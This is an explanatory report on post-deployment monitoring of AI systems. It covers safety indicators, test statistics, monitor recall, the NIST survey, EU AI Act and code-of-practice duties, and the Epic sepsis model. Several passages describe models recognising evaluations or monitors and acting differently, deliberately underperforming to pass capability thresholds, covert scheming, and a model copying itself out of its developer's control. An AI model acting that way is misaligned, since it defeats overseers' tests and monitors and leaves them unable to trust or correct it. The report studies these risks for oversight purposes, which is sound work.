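# Monitoring AI systems after release: commitments drawn from pre-deployment criteria, and where monitoring falls short

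## From a release criterion to a monitoring commitment

Companies that develop AI systems usually test them before release. They measure, for example, how often a chatbot gives harmful answers or whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, and compare the results with limits set beforehand. After release, the system encounters users and situations that the testers didn't choose, and the developer may change it every few weeks. Post-deployment monitoring means checking whether the system still behaves as the tests suggested once people rely on it.

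A *pre-deployment criterion* is a condition, fixed in advance, that a system must meet before anyone puts it to use. Some criteria limit a rate of harm. Others refer to a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. An *evaluation* is a test of a system's abilities or behaviour under conditions the tester controls. Large developers report their evaluations and safeguards in a *system card* at release. *Deployment* means real use, either by the public (external) or by the developer's own staff (internal). A *monitoring commitment* is a stated promise to watch a deployed system for specified signs and respond to them in a specified way. A *monitor* is the person, rule or model that watches the system and flags some of what it reviews.

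Pre-deployment evaluations need monitoring to supplement them, partly because most evaluations take place in controlled settings and because a generative system can respond differently to the same input on different occasions. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) make both points in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that testers cannot fully anticipate how a system will behave in complex social settings. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes assessment after release as a comparison of real outcomes with the earlier risk analysis. That comparison only works if the earlier analysis made claims specific enough to turn out wrong.

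### The chain from hazard to response

A hypothetical health company offers a chatbot in a messaging app to answer questions about over-the-counter medicines. The chatbot combines a language model rented from an AI developer with the company's own written instructions and a database of medicine leaflets. The company expects about 20,000 dosing questions a day.

The hazard is that someone takes too much paracetamol because the chatbot recommended too high a dose. Based on this hazard, the company sets a criterion that fewer than 1 in 1,000 dosing answers may exceed the maximum dose on the leaflet. It then designs a test in which staff ask the chatbot 3,000 dosing questions and pharmacists check every answer. No answer exceeds the maximum. The company now claims that, in use, the chatbot recommends an excessive dose in fewer than 1 in 1,000 dosing answers.

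The words "in use" cover more than the test did. The pharmacists checked one version of the system on one set of questions. Their result applies to the public only if users ask roughly the questions the testers asked and the model, instructions and leaflets stay the same. Where the design relies on a human pharmacist taking over, for instance when a user mentions liver disease, the handover must also happen. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own indicator, an alert threshold, a response and a person responsible for carrying it out.

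| What must hold | Indicator | Alert level | Response | Person responsible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users ask the kinds of question in the test | Share of 500 randomly chosen conversations a week that fit no test category | Above 5% | Write questions of the missing kinds and run them within a week | Head of testing |
| The system is the one that passed the test | Daily comparison of model, instructions and leaflets with the tested versions | Any difference | Rerun the test; until it passes, send dosing questions to a pharmacist | Release manager |
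| Users with liver disease reach a pharmacist | Share of such conversations that end in a handover | Below 99% | Block automatic dosing answers in these conversations | Chief pharmacist |
| Doses stay within the leaflet maximum | Automatic comparison of each dose with the leaflet | Above 1 in 10,000 answers over a week, or any report of injury | Suspend dosing answers and investigate | Chief pharmacist |

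The last row checks the claim itself, and its alert level is ten times stricter than the criterion so that the company can act before it breaks its own limit. Such an alert level is an *escalation threshold*, the level of concern at which a flag must lead to human review, intervention or a report to an outside body.

A commitment is only as good as its least complete column. "We will monitor for unsafe advice" gives a vague indicator and leaves the columns to its right blank, so a company could keep that promise while the advice was poisoning people.

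The company also has to plan before launch how it will collect the data for the columns. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about exposure, failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. If the company records twelve excessive doses but doesn't count the dosing questions in the same period, it cannot calculate a rate or use the fourth row of the table.

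### Safety performance indicators

Engineers working on self-driving vehicles have made this structure most explicit. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, is based on the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument breaks a broad claim ("the vehicle is acceptably safe in this city") into narrower and narrower ones, until a test or measurement can support each. The standard also requires *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a particular claim in the safety case still holds.

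Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, require an indicator to have a threshold and a claim that becomes false when the measurement crosses it. The threshold is needed because a figure such as 1% missed detections on one camera can't be judged until someone states how good the camera has to be. A figure that lacks either the threshold or the claim is an ordinary performance indicator, which may be useful but does not check safety. User satisfaction with the chatbot would be an example.

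Philip Koopman, who worked with UL on the standard, sorts the indicators by what they check. In *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020) he starts with system-level events, such as collisions and near misses. Other indicators check the design's assumptions against data from the field. If the design allows for one corrupted network packet in a million and vehicles lose every tenth packet, something is wrong even if nobody has crashed. He also wants to count surprises, such as objects that the vehicle keeps reclassifying, and to measure how often the fallback systems activate and succeed. A fallback that works 90% of the time when the safety case assumed 99% fails ten times as often as planned. The same calculation applies to the chatbot's handovers to a pharmacist.

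Collisions and injuries are *lagging* indicators because they measure harm that has already happened. *Leading* indicators show trouble earlier. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) notes that UL 4600 does not accept reliance on lagging indicators alone. For the chatbot, a hospital's report of a poisoning would be a lagging indicator, while the number of excessive doses that a filter caught before the user saw them would be a leading one.

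An indicator also differs from an alarm on a single machine. Koopman and Kane imagine a budget of one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. One vehicle's incident may be the one the budget allows, so it has to be judged against the whole fleet's record. If the fleet has driven exactly 100 million kilometres and the true rate matches the budget, chance alone would produce four or more incidents about 2% of the time. Four incidents would therefore be good reason to doubt the safety case, but one would not.

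A tripped indicator in a monitoring report shows that its claim is false, but, as Ratiu and colleagues stress, the claim can also be false when the indicator hasn't tripped. For example, the chatbot's automatic check might recognise "4,000 mg" and miss "take eight tablets". To catch such cases, they propose a second layer of indicators, the simplest of which counts losses that occurred although no lower-level indicator had tripped. A single poisoning with no tripped indicator in the table would show that the table is missing a row. Their paper is a conceptual analysis, so it remains open how well such a second layer works in a real fleet. They also list ways the scheme can fail even with good indicators, such as when the analysis takes too long or the response comes too late to prevent losses.

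UL states that UL 4600 defines neither pass/fail criteria nor acceptable levels of risk. The company in the example therefore has to choose the figure of 1 in 1,000 itself and defend it.

### How long a test result stays valid

*Drift* is a change, after testing, in a system's inputs, users, setting or behaviour that makes the test results less applicable. The medicine chatbot might drift because the AI developer updates the rented model, because winter brings questions about combined cold remedies, or because users learn to trust the chatbot and start asking about prescription drugs. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) singles out the rented model, which its owner can change without notice. The company therefore cannot assume that it is still using the version it tested.

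Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers specify how long a safety case holds, which events trigger a new evaluation (a model update, a jump in ability, a wider deployment) and which measurable limits mark the end of its validity. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports their review of Google DeepMind's public argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on it. They made the recommendation because the argument depends on the model lacking certain abilities, such as awareness of its own situation, and developers work to improve several of those abilities to make their products more useful. The reviewers' criticisms are more serious if DeepMind used the safety case to decide on deployment,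 but they could not tell whether it had done so or had meant the case as research.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, and similar proposals turn the recommendation into record-keeping. *R-BED* describes a register in which every piece of evidence has an owner, a review date and a list of the components it depends on, such as the model, its prompts and the monitoring set-up. The consequence of a change varies with its size and with how much the evidence depends on the changed component. If the chatbot's test result depends critically on the model, a patch to the model calls for a review, a minor update calls for a retest, and a major update invalidates the result. If the evidence depends only peripherally on a component, even a major change to that component calls for no more than a review.

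A commitment can also restrict what the system does between a change and the retest. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that writes software. It limits a claim about the agent to three months and to one combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions. After any change to that combination, the agent may propose code but may not merge it until the evaluation has run again. The medicine chatbot's second row works the same way, with a pharmacist standing in until the retest.

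The aviation standard DO-330 goes further. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), it treats earlier approval as void after a relevant change unless the applicant shows that the approval still holds, whereas documents that govern AI systems stay valid indefinitely by default. The paper recommends that each such document state which events end its validity, when it expires regardless of events, and who must start the revalidation. The time limit is useful because event triggers only catch changes that somebody notices, and a slow shift in who uses the chatbot, or for what, produces no event.

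Lee and colleagues give a pattern for arguing that a system remains acceptably safe after an update. It requires a controlled update process, no significant decline from the previous version, safety performance indicators within bounds declared beforehand, and a record of who approved the result.

### What a passed test leaves open

Even without drift, a clean test result is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run. This rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call it the 95% upper bound.

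For the chatbot's 3,000 clean answers, the bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000, so the test was just large enough to support the company's criterion. At 20,000 dosing questions a day, that rate would mean up to 20 excessive doses a day. If the messaging app becomes popular and the chatbot answers 10 million dosing questions a day, the same bound would mean up to 10,000. The real number may be zero, but the test result is consistent with either figure. To lower the bound to one excessive dose a day at that volume, the company would need 30 million clean trials.

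The gap is even wider for systems that could cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues write that safety-critical industries typically demand failure probabilities on the order of one in a billion, and that no known method can demonstrate such a figure by testing a system only from the outside. By the formula above, demonstrating it would take 3 billion trials without a failure.

The bound is also too optimistic, because the formula assumes independent trials drawn from the same population as real use. If the staff wrote the 3,000 questions by varying 30 templates, and answers within a template succeed or fail together, the test amounts to 30 independent trials and the bound rises to about 10%. One day of real traffic at the larger scale contains over 3,000 times as many questions as the test, and they are the questions users actually ask. Some developers have begun to use this traffic to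 compare their pre-release estimates with what they find later.

Running more trials does not correct for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Rao and colleagues report that some models have detected evaluations, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in deployment. If so, every trial is biased in the same direction, and a larger sample does not remove the error. This is a minor worry for dosing advice but a serious one where the criterion is a capability threshold, since a model that deliberately underperformed would pass. Barrett and colleagues say that evaluations work only for a limited time, because a model that becomes stealthy enough will defeat the tests for stealth.

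Monitoring real use helps but is not a complete answer, because a model might also recognise the monitor. Developers can look for signs of this in the model's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts. Researchers whose work Rao and colleagues review call the early results promising but expect a trade-off, because developers may have to accept slightly weaker models, or pay more to run them, to keep that reasoning useful to a monitor.

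### What monitoring can detect

How much a monitor finds depends first on its *coverage*, the share of a system's activity that it sees. Suppose reviewers read a random fraction *s* of all conversations, and *k* conversations contain a problem. The reviewers miss all *k* with probability (1 − *s*)^*k*, so they see at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. If they read 1% of conversations, their chance of seeing at least one problem is just under 10% when 10 conversations contain one, 63% when 100 do, and about 95% when 300 do.

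So small random samples suit common problems. They are also better at showing that a problem exists than at finding the people it affects. In the example with 100 problems, reviewers will on average read one and leave 99 unread. The calculation also assumes that problems are scattered across the traffic. If reviewers sample whole accounts, and a single account produced all 100 problems, they have a 1% chance of seeing any of them.

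Rare problems call for a monitor that reads everything, which in practice means an automatic one. Its *recall* is the share of real problems within its coverage that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless activity that it flags. Suppose that once in 100,000 conversations, a user describes an accidental overdose and the medicine chatbot replies with routine advice. In 10 million conversations, this happens 100 times. A monitor with 90% recall flags 90 of them. If its false-alarm rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags marks a real problem.

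Reading those flags at two minutes each takes about 336 hours, or 42 people working an eight-hour day, for every 10 million conversations. The company can add a second, slower check. If that check keeps 90% of the true flags and discards 99% of the false ones, about 81 true flags and 100 false ones remain, which one person could read in a day, but recall drops from 90% to 81%. Raising the escalation threshold also reduces false flags and lowers recall, but more crudely.

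Recall is also the hardest of these figures to measure, because the missed problems are somewhere among the unflagged conversations. Reading a random sample of those conversations is unlikely to find any when problems are rare. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a problem, a sample of 10,000 would contain 0.1 problems on average, even before excluding those the monitor flagged. Developers therefore tend to estimate recall on examples they planted or collected beforehand, but like other test results, that estimate may not hold in real use. Koopman suggests a partial solution for vehicles in which three sensors vote on what is ahead, where engineers can count how often one sensor is outvoted. Similarly, a company could run two different monitors on the same conversations and study those that only one flags, though it would still learn nothing about problems that both miss.

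### What NIST found

In March 2026, NIST published AI 800-4, a broad survey by Rao and colleagues of current difficulties in monitoring. Seven of its eight authors worked at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April and May 2025 the center held three workshops: one with 33 specialists from federal agencies, one with 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and one with 157 participants. The staff also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the collected material by theme.

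The report counts a system as post-deployment once it is in at least partial working operation, and it takes monitoring to mean any type of measurement of the system and the components it directly interacts with, continuous or not. This is wider than a monitoring commitment, because it requires neither a criterion to start from nor a response at the end. It distinguishes six categories, here applied to the medicine chatbot:

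| Category | NIST's question, in short | In the medicine chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Doses above the leaflet maximum |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Outages and slow answers |
| Human factors | Is it transparent and of high quality for people? | Users who take it for a human pharmacist |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Attempts to make it ignore its instructions |
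| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Rules on medical advice and personal data |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | People who put off seeing a doctor |

Many of the gaps in the report correspond to columns that the invented company filled in easily. Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted deviation thresholds that would trigger a review. They were unsure what to measure and what the plan was for anomalies. They also asked who should monitor the system, who should fix incidents, and how often to re-evaluate. The correct answers needed to check a system's output are often late, expensive or missing, which also makes drift hard to detect.

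Other obstacles arise between organisations. A company that builds on another developer's model cannot inspect its inner workings, and the developer often cannot see how the company uses it. Activity logs may contain personal data that the company cannot legally share. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and the developer cannot monitor all the copies or recall them. Participants also doubted that companies have enough incentive to monitor and report incidents, since monitoring costs money, customers may not want to pay for it, and a company that reports an incident mostly harms itself.

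The report documents what practitioners and researchers find difficult, but does not measure how well any monitor performs. Its literature review stops in June 2025, so it leaves out the newest systems. NIST has continued the work, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes the agency's plans to update its incident-response guidance and study how logging should change for AI systems. Monitoring is already an explicit requirement elsewhere, as in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

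### Questions to ask of a deployed system

Real developers rarely publish anything like the medicine chatbot's table. An outsider has to piece the chain together from system cards, company policies, incident reports and sometimes news reports, and usually finds some links missing. Five questions help to identify which ones.

1. Was there a criterion before release, specific enough that the system could have failed it?
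2. Did the monitoring follow from that criterion and its assumptions, or did the developer watch something else that was easier to measure?
3. Did the monitor see the problem? If it did not, the problem may have lain outside its coverage, or the monitor may have looked at it and raised no flag.
4. Who found the problem: the developer's own monitor, its staff, users, outside researchers, or the people who were harmed?
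5. What did the developer do, how soon, and had it committed to that response beforehand?

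## Monitoring duties in the EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that sell *high-risk* AI systems, such as hiring tools or AI in medical devices, to monitor them after the sale. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots, also have monitoring duties, but these are worded more loosely, and a code of practice fills in the detail. The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market the *provider* and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*.

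### A recruitment tool under the Act

In a hypothetical example, a software company sells a tool that ranks job applications, and a supermarket chain uses it to sort 200,000 applications a year. Recruiters read the 50,000 that the tool ranks highest, and the chain rejects the rest. The software company is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer.

The provider's duties begin before the sale. Under the European Commission's text of Article 9, it must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". It must also test the tool against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it defined beforehand. These are in effect pre-deployment criteria, but the Act gives no figures, so the provider must set them. It decides that the tool must pass on at least 90% of the applicants whom experienced recruiters would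 call suitable. This share may differ by no more than 3 percentage points between women and men, or between applicants over 55 and everyone else.

For the test, the provider uses old applications from 4,000 people whom recruiters had rated suitable, half of them women. The tool passes on 92% of the men and 91% of the women. With 2,000 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 1.7 points, so the true gap is probably below 3 points. But only 200 of the 4,000 are over 55. If the tool also shows a one-point gap between them and younger applicants, the true gap could still be about 5 points. A careful provider would collect more applications from older people before claiming that the tool meets the criterion. But Article 9 doesn't specify how certain the provider has to be, so a provider could report the one-point gap without collecting more data.

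Article 15 requires the provider to declare the tool's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The tool must also perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, so the supermarket chain can check the declared accuracy against the tool's performance in use. The same article covers systems that keep learning after release, whose own outputs can distort what they learn next. This could happen to a ranking tool that learned from the chain's hiring decisions, because the chain only hires people the tool has put forward.

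The data for such checks come partly from logs. Under Article 12, the tool must be able to record events automatically, in enough detail for the provider and the deployer to monitor it. It might log its version number, each applicant's score and each time a recruiter overrules it. These logs would show a sudden change in scores after an update, but not whether the tool still passes on 90% of suitable applicants, because nobody has read the applications it rejected.

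To find out, recruiters would have to read a random sample of the rejected applications. If one in five applicants is suitable and the tool performs as it did in the test, about 23 of every 1,000 rejected applications come from suitable people. If the tool gets worse and passes on only 85% of suitable applicants, the number rises to about 40. At three minutes each, reading 1,000 applications takes 50 hours.

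### The monitoring plan and the employer's part

Article 72 of the Act requires the provider to plan such checks. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its lifetime, to evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk and accuracy. Waiting for complaints would hardly count as active collection. Where relevant, the monitoring must also cover the tool's interaction with other AI systems. That arguably includes the chatbots applicants use to write their applications, since a tool tested on letters that people wrote themselves may rank letters written by chatbots quite differently.

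The monitoring system must follow a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation the provider prepares before the sale. The findings feed into the risk analysis under Article 9, so the text of the law connects the criterion, the test and the monitoring. But Article 72 doesn't require the plan to include an alert level, a deadline for responding or the name of a responsible person, so a vague promise might satisfy its wording.

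The supermarket chain holds much of the data. Article 26 requires deployers such as the chain to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and to inform the provider "where relevant". If the chain has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also assign competent people to oversee the tool and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. These duties do not guarantee that the provider receives the results of the 50-hour reading exercise, so a sensible provider would include the exercise in its instructions and its contract.

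Deployers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is short for recruitment, because an employer may need longer to judge a new employee's performance. If the employer deletes the logs at the legal minimum, nobody can compare the tool's scores with how people later performed.

Some checks also need sensitive data. Comparing pass rates by ethnic group requires knowing or estimating applicants' ethnicity, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and widened an exception for bias checks. Deployers as well as providers may now process such data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including anonymised or synthetic data, would not be adequate. They must delete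 the data once they have corrected the bias. The exception does not require deployers to look for bias.

### When a finding becomes a serious incident

The provider must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The Springlex edition of the Act lists these as death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by the recruitment tool would fall under the last of these.

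Article 73 requires a report as soon as the provider has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit falls to 10 days for a death and to two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach that harms people in several member states. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate and correct the problem, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authorities have seven days to take appropriate measures.

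These deadlines suit events that somebody notices, such as an injury. Discrimination by a ranking tool may appear only in statistics, since a rejected applicant can't see how the tool treated anyone else. If the provider never compares pass rates by age, it may never become aware of the incident, in which case the 15-day period never begins. If it does compare them, it has to decide how large a gap counts as an incident, because Article 72 doesn't set an alert level. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on incident reporting in September 2025, almost eight weeks after the Act's deadline for it.

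### What the Omnibus changed

A common template could have closed some of these gaps. Chapter IX of the original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, and a list of the elements each plan had to contain, by 2 February 2026. The Omnibus replaced that obligation with a duty to publish guidance, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. In its 2025 proposal, the Commission presented the removal as giving companies more flexibility. According to the final text, it also lets providers fit their monitoring to their own organisation.

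Flexibility makes sense for the choice of indicators, because a recruitment tool and a medical scanner fail in different ways, but less so for the parts that every plan needs. Without a required list of those parts, one provider's plan may set alert levels while another's states only general aims, and a regulator will find them hard to compare. Providers that want help earlier can use national guidance, such as the post-market monitoring section of the *Technical documentation guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

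The Omnibus also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including Articles 9, 12, 15 and 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The voluntary template may therefore arrive only three months before the first of these dates.

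Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, and the postponement doesn't mention them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the general application date remained 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* accordingly lists monitoring and incident reporting as applicable from that day for AI in regulated products. But these duties have little to apply to so far, because the requirements against which a provider would monitor are not yet in force. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the main duties apply, which on a plain reading includes every one on sale today, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

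Under the exemption, if the software company lawfully sells one copy of its recruitment tool on 1 December 2027, it can go on selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. Only a significant design change ends the exemption, except that systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A tool's performance can drift badly without any such change. The exemption also gives the company a reason not to improve an old tool.

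The Omnibus strengthened companies' commitments in one respect. It gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. When the AI Office investigates such a system, the company can offer commitments, and the office can make them binding. A company that breaks a binding commitment risks fines and daily penalties. For example, a developer under investigation could commit to weekly sampling with a fixed alert level, and the AI Office could enforce that commitment.

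### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The recruitment tool has one stated purpose, whereas people use a general-purpose model for millions of tasks, many of which its developer never considered. The Act places extra duties on developers of models with *systemic risk*, meaning risk of large-scale harm from a model's advanced capabilities. It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These developers must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They must also evaluate their models and assess and reduce systemic risks, but the Act has no equivalent of Article 72 for them.

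Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter starts from *risk acceptance criteria*. For each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over the model, the developer defines measurable tiers, normally in terms of what the model can do. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level. The developer must explain why a given tier is acceptable, allow a safety margin and hold back the model if the risk is too high. The tiers resemble the capability thresholds in developers' own safety frameworks.

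After release, the developer must gather information that could show the risk is no longer acceptable. The code thus ties monitoring to the release decision more directly than Article 72 does. It suggests methods such as user feedback, rewards for people who find flaws, searches of public forums for signs of misuse, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. The developer must consider these methods but need not adopt any particular one. The developer must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already passed the full process.

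Suppose a developer releases a model because tests show it can't guide a beginner through producing a dangerous virus. Six weeks later, outside researchers find that it can when connected to a laboratory-planning program. The finding undermines the reason for the release, so the developer has to reassess the risk and update its *model report*, the document in which it justified the release to the AI Office. If the developer itself wants to add the program to its product, it must complete the reassessment first. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report at least every six months even if nothing has gone wrong, though the code allows exceptions, for example when the model and its use have not changed.

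The code's incident deadlines largely match those of Article 73. The code also adds a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights and a model copying itself out of the developer's control.

| Event | High-risk system | General-purpose model under the code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
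| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

For models, the deadline applies to the first report. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission has published a reporting template. According to act legal, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make developers slightly more willing to report honestly.

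Like Article 72, however, the code sets no minimum coverage or recall, so a developer could follow the suggested methods and still examine only a small part of the model's use. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because the full model reports go to the AI Office and the public sees at most a summary.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code of practice in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties still apply to Meta, which has to show by other means that it complies. The Omnibus confirms that providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but also states that such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity.

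Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must report such incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a published framework,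 and incident reports within 72 hours. Both laws encourage monitoring indirectly, because a developer has to detect an incident before it can report one. But unlike Article 72 and the European code, neither law contains a general duty to collect evidence on whether a released model still meets the criteria for its release.

### Whether the methods exist

A company subject to the European rules might object that they require methods nobody has developed yet. The legislation offers some support for this. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests that adequate ones are not yet available. The Omnibus cites delays in technical standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The NIST survey also found that practitioners lack agreed baselines and thresholds.

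The objection is weak for the recruitment tool. Comparing pass rates between groups and reading a random sample of rejected applications require only ordinary statistics. It is harder to get data from the supermarket chain, which is a matter for contracts, and to decide how large a gap is tolerable, which is a matter for standards bodies or regulators. Neither has to wait for a scientific advance. Article 72 also requires monitoring only in proportion to the technology and its risks, so a provider doesn't have to prove that it catches every error.

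The objection has more force for general-purpose models, where recall is hard to measure and a model may recognise its monitor. The code cannot solve these problems, but it can require developers to monitor their models, let outsiders do the same and report what they find, all of which is possible with imperfect tools. But a developer or the AI Office might then mistake an uneventful monitoring report for proof that the model is safe.

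Postponing the duties until the methods mature also has a drawback, because the people who write standards learn from real deployments, and providers have less reason to collect that evidence while no law requires it. Immature methods are a good reason to let providers choose how to monitor, but a plan should still state what result would count as a failure and what the provider would then do, since a company can write down both before the measurement is perfected.

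## Medical AI: the Epic sepsis model and FDA monitoring plans

The Epic Sepsis Model, one of the most widely used predictive AI models in hospitals, performed much worse in practice than its developer, Epic Systems, had reported. The model predicts sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but the condition is hard to recognise while it develops. Epic, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

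The model combines items from a patient's record, such as laboratory results and medication, into a score from 0 to 100, which it recalculates several times an hour. Epic recommended that hospitals set the alert level between 5 and 8. It reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, measured as the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1.

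### What the Michigan study found

In June 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, comparing scores from their hospital with the patients' later outcomes. According to Physician's Weekly (2021), the study covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, and 7% of the hospitalisations involved sepsis. The AUROC was only 0.63. The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of all hospitalisations.

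In every 1,000 hospitalisations, about 70 patients had sepsis. The model flagged about 180 patients, of whom about 22 (12%) had sepsis, and missed nearly 50 others who had it.

Much of the gap comes from how Epic defined sepsis. According to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the University of Michigan IHPI's account of the study, Epic identified sepsis cases from hospital bills, and hospitals bill inconsistently. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Wong told MedCity News (2021) that Epic had in effect trained the model to find patients the hospital would bill for sepsis. His co-author Karandeep Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis, but he thought its definition was not the one that matters to patients. Hospitals want to learn about sepsis before their doctors notice it, and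 Epic's figure did not measure how well the model helps them do so.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They calculated the model's accuracy three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
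| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than guessing on the scores that could have given a doctor new information. The first version used antibiotics as an input, so the score could rise because a doctor had already suspected an infection. Kamran and colleagues call this *label leakage*. Their last row may somewhat understate the model's value, because the model has less data early in a stay, and a doctor who orders a blood test doesn't necessarily suspect sepsis.

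### Why hospitals had not seen the shortfall

No one was required to check how well the Epic sepsis model worked. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* says that the model did not need a review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical products, and that no formal system tracked its performance across hospitals. That left validation to each hospital. The Michigan researchers, as quoted by Healthcare Innovation, also blamed how easily a hospital could switch on a model inside record software it already had.

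They criticised the confidential documents in which companies describe how well their models perform. According to Fierce Healthcare, Epic replied that customers could see the model's formula, its inputs and data on its accuracy. But those data measured accuracy as Epic defined it. To find the shortfall, a hospital had to define sepsis clinically, apply that definition to thousands of its own records and discard the late scores.

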